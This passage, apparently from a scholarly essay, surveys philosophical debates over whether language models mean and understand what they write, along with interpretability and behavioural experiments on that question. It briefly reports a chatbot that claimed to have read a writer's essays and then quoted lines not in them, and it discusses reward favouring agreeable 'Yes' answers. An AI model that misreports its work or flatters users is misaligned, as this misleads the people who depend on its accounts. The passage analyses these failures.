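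They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, more important for some concepts than others. In their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but not the part about what coconuts look like. Similarly, people had a meaningful word for water before they knew that it was H₂O.

Millière and Buckner (2026) set out several problems with this account in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then changing one belief could change the meaning of every other concept. Two people with different opinions about the postal service might never mean quite the same thing by "stamp". Connections between words also don't seem to be enough to make a sentence true or false. Similarly, a street plan shows how streets connect, but if two towns have the same layout, it doesn't show which town it represents.

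The philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory includes connections to what a creature perceives and does. A model trained only on text doesn't perceive or act in any straightforward way. It may also have learned only which words tend to go together, without learning that one claim is a reason to accept another. Related theories explain meaning through a speaker's conscious picture of the world, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the difficulty that they would have to explain a model's meanings differently.

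Conceptual role theory is most convincing for words such as "justice" and "prime number", and least convincing for "red". If the theory is roughly right, a model trained on text could have most of the meaning of some words and only a small part of the meaning of others.

### A name for someone you have never met

According to another reply to the octopus argument, words need to refer to things, but the speaker doesn't have to know much about those things. Suppose Luke, a logic student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then sends a friend the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

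Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. So the name refers to Peano because of its history, in which speakers passed it from one to another until it reached Luke, and not because of Luke's beliefs. Ant tracks in the sand that happened to look like the same sentence wouldn't refer to Peano, because they have no such history.

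Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam illustrated it by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but still refer to elms when they say "elm" because they rely on experts who know the difference.

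Suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and produces the same false claim. Its training data is more than bare form, because people had already used the name to refer to Peano. The model's use of the name might inherit that reference even without access to the history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the name. They don't claim to have a decisive argument that it belongs, but they think a chatbot that converses normally looks more like Luke than like the ants.

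Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, they haven't refuted everything Bender and Koller claimed. Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn the connection between "coconut" and coconuts, while Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the word can have that connection in the model's output whether or not the model has learned it. Both could be true, in which case the octopus's word "coconut" would refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't find one. Mandelkern and Linzen also leave open whether the model itself, and not just its words, refers to anything.

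The main objection is that it isn't clear a model can intend anything. Saul Kripke, whose work the argument relies on, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Millière and Buckner describe several responses. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can substitute for this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name.

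New names are harder to explain, because there is no earlier use for the model to inherit. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was arrested and executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intended to refer to him, if attributing intentions to it is the best way to explain its behaviour. Stone and Stojnić disagree, arguing that a person who had muddled up their history might write the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and the description would still be about Robespierre.

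### Does meaning need an intention?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues' 2021 claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" also centres on the need for an intention. They argue that readers are used to looking for a speaker's intention behind any text, but that a model has none, so the meaning readers find in its output is an illusion. Their claim was mainly about meaning, though people often use the phrase to say that models repeat memorised text. Models do memorise some passages, but, as Millière and Buckner note, they also produce new text.

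A philosophical tradition going back to Paul Grice in 1957 holds that meaning depends on intention. For Grice, a speaker means something by a remark if they intend it to affect the listener's thoughts, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. Other philosophers have used intentions to explain which word a speaker has used. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", for example, they would say that "racket" is the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker had in mind.

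Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić describe the dispute as a conflict between three claims that can't all be true:

- what chatbots write is meaningful
- words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate
- chatbots have no such intentions

They think the last claim is probably true because training rewards particular text, whatever it means. Suppose a user says, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." The reward might favour "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. The model could then be showing a preference for beginning with "Yes", without aiming to tell the user anything.

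Bender, Gebru and colleagues reject the claim that the output is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić accept it, but reject the idea that meaning requires an intention, which they think is wrong about human speech too. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The speaker would lose the point in a quiz, because the sentence is false. The word "rats" still has its usual meaning, even though the speaker didn't intend to say it.

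According to Stone and Stojnić, which word a speaker produces depends on the mental process that selected it, and what the word means depends on its history and the conventions of the language. Language models have a comparable process. During training, a model learns to represent "racket" differently when words like "tennis" appear nearby than when words like "din" do, and this difference influences what it writes next. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

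The comparison with human word selection isn't exact. Models work with tokens, which often don't match whole words. Millière and Buckner note that this makes it debatable whether models produce the same words people do. Stone and Stojnić accept exceptions, such as when a glitch token leads a model to produce something that only looks like a word.

Pronouns are a harder case, because most philosophers think that what "she" refers to depends on whom the speaker has in mind. Stone and Stojnić argue that the structure of the conversation determines the reference. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers tend to take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even when the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. This is good evidence that a speaker's intention can't always override the grammar, but it doesn't show that intentions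 never matter. Their account of chatbots requires that stronger conclusion, at least for sentences that depend on context.

They also argue that critics of chatbots should want the output to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it had read every word, then quoted lines that weren't in the essays. The obvious criticism is that what it wrote was false, and a sentence can be false only if it means something. If the meaning were only an illusion, critics would have to say that the chatbot produced text that readers tend to interpret as a false claim, which seems needlessly roundabout.

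Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" for a chatbot's sentences, because a program that stitched together passages from other texts could meet it. They also think that true sentences would not be enough to make chatbots good. Extravagant flattery, or an offer of help designed to keep someone talking, can be manipulative even when every word is true.

Roman Krzanowski takes the opposite view, that the meaning of a model's output comes from the people who read it, just as the copied hieroglyphs mean something to an Egyptologist but not to the person who copied them. He thinks a system would need states that could be right or wrong from its own point of view, and so be answerable to the facts, to have meanings of its own. He doesn't think current models have such states, or that becoming conscious would be enough to give them these states, since the person who copied the hieroglyphs is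 conscious too.

He replies to the objection that models inherit meaning from their training data by arguing that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would also write fluently. This shows that fluency isn't evidence of meaning, but it doesn't refute the externalists. They would agree that the nonsense model's words refer to nothing, because nobody ever used those words to refer to anything. They think reference depends on a word's history as well as on what happens inside the speaker, so two equally fluent models could differ in whether their words refer.

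The hieroglyph example is also better evidence that a model lacks understanding than that its words lack meaning. Nobody could read hieroglyphs in 1800, yet the inscriptions still meant what the Egyptians had used them to say, and later scholars discovered that meaning rather than creating it. Krzanowski's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what the model itself means or understands, a question Stone and Stojnić don't claim to have settled.

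### Attributing a whole mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever resolve the conflict by accepting that chatbots have intentions. Their *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question about the capital of France. They hold that people who say this mean it literally, and are as entitled to say it of ChatGPT as of a person. Answering a question involves understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and intending to respond. They conclude that if ChatGPT really answers questions, it must have these mental states too.

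They also criticise two common arguments against machine minds. The first is that a language model is "just" autocomplete. A Van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but it isn't just pigments in oil, because it also has artistic value. Millière and Buckner similarly warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. The second argument is that models can't have minds because they make strange errors. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts.

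These are good criticisms, but they only remove reasons for denying that a model has a mind. The positive argument depends on taking the everyday observations literally, which may be a mistake. People also say that a search "found" something without believing it was looking. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging users' own words into questions, and users felt they were talking to someone sympathetic. Any method that starts from how people naturally describe a conversation has to explain why such descriptions were wrong about ELIZA but are right about ChatGPT.

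Stone and Stojnić raise a different problem. They think Cappelen and Dever don't explain what in ChatGPT's process for producing replies would count as an intention to communicate, even though engineers know a good deal about that process.

### What changes when training includes more than text?

These arguments about text alone apply well to GPT-2, but many current assistants have also trained on images and on the results of their own actions, such as whether their code works.

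Images weaken the octopus argument considerably. An octopus that had seen enough captioned photographs could probably pick out a coconut. If Harnad is right that people who know enough words can learn the rest from definitions, images could also help with words for things that never appear in a picture. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on both images and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. They also point out that the models of 2022 still lacked much of what people know, such as how their own behaviour would change their surroundings.

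Adding images doesn't answer Searle's argument, because he would treat the signals from a camera as more symbols. It doesn't answer the argument about intentions either, since a model could recognise coconuts perfectly without intending to tell anyone about them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think the emphasis on images is mistaken. As Millière and Buckner describe their position, a model needs neither images nor a body to represent the world, and neither is sufficient. Whether a model represents the world depends on whether training selected its internal states for carrying information about the world. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. Responding to a bee is a mistake about flies only if the state's function is to detect flies, and evolution could have given it that function by favouring frogs that caught flies.

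Predicting the next token seems to give a network's internal states functions that concern text. But post-training can reward a model for factual accuracy, and Mollo and Millière argue that this gives some of its states the function of representing the world, even if the model only ever receives text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that such functions may be needed in addition to the inherited history that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on.

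If this theory is right, a model's connection to the world depends on what its post-training rewarded. Because raters can't check every claim, the connection should be better for the name "Madrid" than for the name of an obscure official. Rewards based on the results of actions, such as whether code works, don't depend on a rater's judgment. They are a promising source of grounding, although so far mainly for words about software.

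### Which disputes are about facts?

Millière and Buckner argue that people often reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they start from different theories of meaning, which also determine what they count as evidence. For an externalist, a word's history can determine what it refers to, and no one could learn that history by examining the network alone. The inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth, for example, had the same beliefs. Piantadosi and Hill think the internal connections matter most. An experiment that found well-organised concepts in a model would support their account, but an externalist couldn't use it to determine whether the word "Peano" refers to Peano.

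Some of the disagreements are factual. Researchers can test whether a text-trained model could pick out a coconut after seeing very few examples, or whether its internal states change in the right way when the situation it is describing changes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that the grounding debate should depend on such studies as well as on thought experiments. Whether models have intentions could also be partly a factual question, if the two sides first agreed on what an intention in a network would look like.

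Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same experimental results. Suppose a model reasons correctly about coconuts, detects contradictions in what someone says about them, and corrects its own mistakes, but has never processed a picture of one. Some people would say it understands the word "coconut", and others that understanding requires perception. If both groups agree about how the model will behave and what is happening inside it, they are disagreeing about how to use the word "understand".

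Some people who say that a model doesn't understand mean that it has no conscious experience of meaning. That is a further claim about the model, not just a choice of words, but there is no agreed way to test it. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers and cognitive scientists who study the question think that current language models are unlikely to be conscious.

The choice of words can still matter, because people rely on what "understand" normally implies. Someone who hears that a model understands contracts will expect it to notice when two clauses conflict, even in a contract unlike any in its training data. Researchers can test whether it does this without first settling the Chinese Room debate.

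## What do experiments show about whether models understand?

### Everyday situations

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested whether GPT-3 understood everyday life by describing situations and letting the model continue. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran the prompts. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has a stained suit and a clean bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer wears the bathing suit to court.

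In MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They thought it had predicted a death because sentences about death often follow phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it."

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests, which Marcus and Davis counted as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and dropped the ones it handled reasonably, without recording how many. Critics objected that this made the results misleading. The game ran on a version of GPT-3, so the researchers were partly selecting prompts that GPT-3 was known to fail. Marcus and Davis had already called the totals "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 made mistakes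 in commonsense reasoning, but not how often it made them.

Critics also objected to the marking. In one prompt, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, even though the prompt itself describes something nobody does.

The successes are just as hard to interpret. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers as successes. In the grape juice story, the drinker died. Since the story ended badly whatever the person drank, the right answer about bleach is hardly better evidence of understanding than the wrong one about grape juice.

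GPT-3 answered the question about grape juice correctly when the prompt explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others safe, and offered those two options. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but weaker evidence that it had learned nothing about juice.

### The same prompts, later models

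In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed. He scored it 4.5 out of 6, but stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied that testing only old failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They ran 80 of their examples on the newer version, which succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six are there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

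Both sides had a selection problem. If a model fails a prompt partly by bad luck, the next model will probably do better on that prompt even if it is no better overall.

A year later, a forum post called *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's essay correctly. Nine of these came from Marcus's earlier tests of GPT-2. One of the others, from a 1972 doctoral thesis, was a story about buying a toy for a boy who already has one. Marcus and Davis had described this story in 2020 as still beyond the technology. Readers of the post suspected that the prompts were by then in the training data. The tester had reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers, but that is a very small check.

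Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he agreed that they could. But they disagreed about what such failures mean, since Alexander expected the next model to fix most of the particular examples.

Several predictions based on failures like these have since proved wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026). QbitAI (2026) reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

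A high test score doesn't settle whether a model understands, because different processes can produce the same answers. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any test of conversation by looking up sensible replies in a table covering every possible conversation. No real computer could store such a table, but a model's training data may include a test question, or the model may use a shortcut that happens to work on most of the questions. To tell these processes apart, researchers have to look at how the model produces its answers.

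### A board inside the network

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares such as C5 or D6. They gave the model, Othello-GPT, no information about the rules or the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

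They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, while probes on an untrained network got about 26% wrong.

A result like this shows that the network's activity contains enough information to work out the board. A written list of the moves also contains enough information, without keeping track of the board. A powerful probe might therefore be computing the board from the activity rather than finding it already represented there. This is less likely because the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network. Even so, the trained network could contain an accurate board and never use it to choose a move.

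To test that, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because after a single change the next layer restored the square's original colour.

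The predictions did switch, even on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have learned from examples which moves go with those boards. Li and colleagues also changed the squares one at a time to see which affected the move the model rated most likely. The squares that did were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

A simpler probe, which can only look for a single direction in the activity, had failed in these experiments, with at least 20% errors. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network records squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours. With those categories, the simple probe was up to 99.6% accurate. A probe may therefore fail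 only because the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

Nanda and colleagues could then alter the board by addition:

x′ = x + α × d

Here x is the network's activity, d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a particular square, and α sets the strength of the push. The table shows the average number of errors per board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The first column of numbers compares the model's unaltered predictions with the altered board.

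| Change | Errors without intervention | Errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc on a reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc on an unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model in the modest sense that it updates an internal record of the board after each move and uses that record to predict the next one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this two-step procedure as the consensus of several later studies. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that the models learned very similar features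 of the board.

From about the middle of the game, though, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may not always need the complete board to find them. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Altering the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut. The network may also work out the board itself with many separate rules, each covering a few squares.

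Othello is also much simpler than the world people write about. It has 64 squares and exact rules, and the model was trained only on Othello games. Li and colleagues left open whether models trained on ordinary language would build anything similar.

### Dallas, Austin and a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, gives two examples. In one, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their map of the features involved showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". If "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear together, the model could instead have learned the answer as a single association, without the intermediate step through Texas.

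To test the map, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". It also gave the right capitals when they substituted other places, including Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire. A single association between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. But the map also showed a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seemed to be using both the association and the inference.

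In the other example, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model considered possible rhymes before it started the second line, rather than writing most of the line and then looking for one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word about 70% of the time.

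A model that learned by predicting one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead, because doing so improves its predictions of the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how often Haiku plans this way. Their examples of planning, like their other examples, come from the minority of prompts their method could explain. Strong interventions also show what a network can do, which may differ from what it usually does.

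### Good routes from an impossible map

Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by testing whether a model represents its world consistently. They trained models on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The models proposed legal turns almost 100% of the time and usually found a route. In the models trained on the shortest routes, a probe could also identify the current street corner from the network's activity with over 90% accuracy.

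When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running at impossible angles or passing over other streets. By the usual standards, such a model still counts as having learned the map.

The tests rely on an idea from the theory of computation. If two routes lead to the same corner and the trips have the same destination, any series of turns possible after one route is also possible after the other. If the routes lead to different corners, some series of turns should be possible after only one of them. The models trained on shortest routes often failed both tests. For example, they accepted a series of turns after one route but rejected it after another that led to the same corner.

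Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss a failure to track the board. In the researchers' example, a version of Connect Four has such tall columns that a player can nearly always drop a disc into any of them. A program that ignored the board completely would almost never predict an illegal move.

The incoherent map matters when something unexpected happens. A driver who knew Manhattan would find a way around a closed street, but the model often failed to. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut the share of successful journeys from nearly 100% to 67%.

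The training data made a large difference. A model trained on random walks through the streets did much better on the consistency tests and handled detours far better, probably because random walks include turns that no sensible taxi driver would take. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. The most impressive interventions on Othello-GPT also used the version trained on random games. People mostly write about what is sensible or interesting, so ordinary text is more like the championship games than the random ones. The success of Othello-GPT may therefore be a poor guide to what chatbots learn.

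In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has discovered gravity. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

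where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers couldn't recover this law from the model's predictions. It produced a complicated formula with no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

The failure shows that accurate predictions don't require the law that explains them. Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them, and the model didn't need forces to make its predictions either. When the researchers studied Othello models in a similar way, the boards they recovered often had squares of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Training seems to preserve the distinctions that matter for predicting the next token and neglect the rest.

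All these models were small and trained for narrow tasks, so a large chatbot's picture of Manhattan may not be equally bad. Still, the experiments show that a model can produce accurate output, and even yield an accurate probe, while its picture of the world is incoherent.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Vafa also studied chatbots with Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and Sendhil Mullainathan. Their paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), is named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

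The researchers think this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An exam can test people with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, and someone who avoids those mistakes has probably understood. If models misunderstand in other ways, correct answers to the same questions don't show that they understand.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they failed to apply it 55% of the time when recognising examples, and 40% of the time both when writing examples and when editing them. The paper calls this failure rate the potemkin rate.

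The 55% is double the models' actual error rate. Recognising an example was a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be wrong half of the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%. The models gave the wrong answer about 27 or 28 times in 100, which is a lot for a model that has just stated the definition, but far from total failure.

Comparing the models with people is also difficult, because the study didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Psychology students can often define a bias correctly and still fail to spot it in a story. Rhymes are a special case, since tokens hide much of the spelling and all of the sound. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may well have lower failure rates.

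The best evidence in the study comes from comparing each model with itself, not with people. The researchers had each model write an example of a concept, or something that deliberately wasn't one, and later asked the same model which it was. Some models often contradicted themselves, while others rarely did. A model that rejects its own example can't have applied one consistent idea of the concept both times, whatever the correct answer is.

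### Instructions that go against the usual patterns

A model that relied only on familiar word patterns should fail when an instruction requires unfamiliar ones. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), using rules in the style of invented languages. They described each rule in ordinary English and gave no examples of the output. The rules combined features that are rare in real languages with some that don't occur in any, so that the correct output would be unlikely as text.

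They report on three groups of rules:

- In one, they compared a prompt that merely contained certain material with a prompt that told the model to use it. A model that only copied its surroundings should respond to both in much the same way.
- In another, the instructions made the usual similarities between words irrelevant.
- In the third, the model had to translate sentences into a form that looked completely different but kept the relations between their parts.

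The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OLMo model, a Llama base model, and a Qwen model with and without a chain of thought. They collected 50 outputs from each for every rule and checked whether the outputs changed in the direction the instruction required. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The Llama base model showed weaker effects, but the researchers found even these interesting because that model had learned only to predict text.

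Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns, such as which words occur together, can't explain the models' behaviour. They say this refutes the strong "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, their name for the popular idea that models only recombine such patterns. (The tests don't address Bender, Gebru and colleagues' original argument.) They accept that the models still match patterns in some sense, because almost anything counts as a pattern if patterns can be abstract enough.

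The researchers describe their results as an existence proof, "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding", and don't identify what the models represent. They chose the models for different reasons, so the tests can't show whether size or training explains why some succeeded. The paper reports only initial results from part of a larger set of rules. Even the successful models strongly favoured text that looked ordinary, and the researchers suggest that models may have access to a meaning that doesn't control what they write. The potemkin results could have a similar explanation.

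### Three kinds of understanding

A single verdict on whether models understand is unlikely to be right if one experiment finds a working board and another finds an impossible map. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task. They treat understanding as grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three tiers by what the network connects.

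Beckmann and Queloz define conceptual understanding as connecting the many ways in which the same thing can appear. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and its activity peaked only for that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The "rabbit" features in Haiku also fit, since they represented the word before the model wrote it, although the definition doesn't mention planning. Potemkin errors are evidence against this kind of understanding. If a model used one representation both to define a concept and to recognise it, it shouldn't so often define the concept correctly but fail to recognise it.

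State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of how things change. A model connects facts when it goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and Othello-GPT tracks changes on the board. The Manhattan models partly failed at this kind of understanding, because they usually tracked the current location but had no coherent map.

Principled understanding means replacing memorised facts with a compact rule that explains them. Most of the evidence for it comes from small networks and a phenomenon called grokking, which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had memorised its training examples and seemed to have stopped improving, then suddenly began to solve examples it had never seen. Such networks typically become simpler inside as this happens, as if discarding the memorised answers. Haiku's method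 of adding two numbers is probably a mixed case, since it combines an exact rule for the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. The orbital model is the clearest failure, because it predicted the planets' movements accurately without learning the law that connects them.

Higher tiers of understanding don't replace lower ones. Beckmann and Queloz think a model can have all three kinds and still rely on memorised phrases and crude shortcuts elsewhere. The late Othello positions and the direct route from Dallas to Austin fit this view. So success on one task is a poor guide to how the model handles another.

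The grape juice prompts and the invented languages can't be confidently assigned to a tier in this scheme, because the tiers depend on what happens inside the network and those tests measured only the output. Following a new rule from a description alone looks most like principled understanding. To confirm that, someone would have to find the rule in the network's activity, change it, and see whether the translations changed too.

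## Is a false or harmful sentence from a model a lie, an error or nobody's statement?

Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that the cheapest phone in the shop supports 5G, when it doesn't. This is an error if the assistant misread the label and believed what they said, but a lie if they read it correctly. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention that someone else should believe it.

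The assistant might also have ignored the label and said whatever would sell the phone. This is bullshit as Harry Frankfurt defined it in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it, but a bullshitter ignores it, so bullshit can happen to be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about an article of the same name, quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." In this example, the customer thinks the assistant is trying to describe the phone, but the assistant is only trying to sell it.

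These definitions would apply easily to the same sentence from a chatbot only if the chatbot had beliefs and aims. If it has none, the sentence may still be meaningful and false, but it isn't obvious that anyone has lied or made a mistake.

### The argument that all of it is bullshit

The 2024 article that Language Log discusses, by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that ChatGPT's output is bullshit whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth, so it is indifferent to the truth. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to write text that sounds human. Such a system will often be accurate because true sentences often sound right, but a skilled human bullshitter is often accurate too.

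Hicks, Humphries and Slater call this soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are less confident that ChatGPT produces the hard kind. They argue that training works like selection, which can give a thing a function. If ChatGPT's function is to pass for someone with beliefs and purposes, and if a function can count as an intention, then it misleads people about what it is doing.

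They also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the system usually perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. They worry that the word leads engineers to look for better sources of information, even though nothing in the system is trying to report what the sources contain.

The first half of Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument seems to prove too much, since a rock has no intentions either and nobody would call it a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, is good at producing convincing sentences that look like claims. That is a fair reply, but it means that a lack of intentions isn't enough to make something a bullshitter, and that how it produces its sentences matters too. We could then define bullshit for machines by whether a system checks a claim before stating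 it. By that definition, a chatbot that looked up the phone's specification and left out anything it couldn't confirm wouldn't be bullshitting about the phone, even if it had no mind.

The second half describes pretraining better than post-training, in which developers also reward accuracy. Even in pretraining, a model can better predict an argument between two experts if it can tell which of them is mistaken. The point about selection also applies to accuracy, since rewarding accuracy could give a model the function of being accurate, much as Mollo and Millière argue about representing the world. How indifferent a model is to the truth then depends on what its training rewarded, and researchers can test how indifferent it is.

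### Measuring indifference to truth

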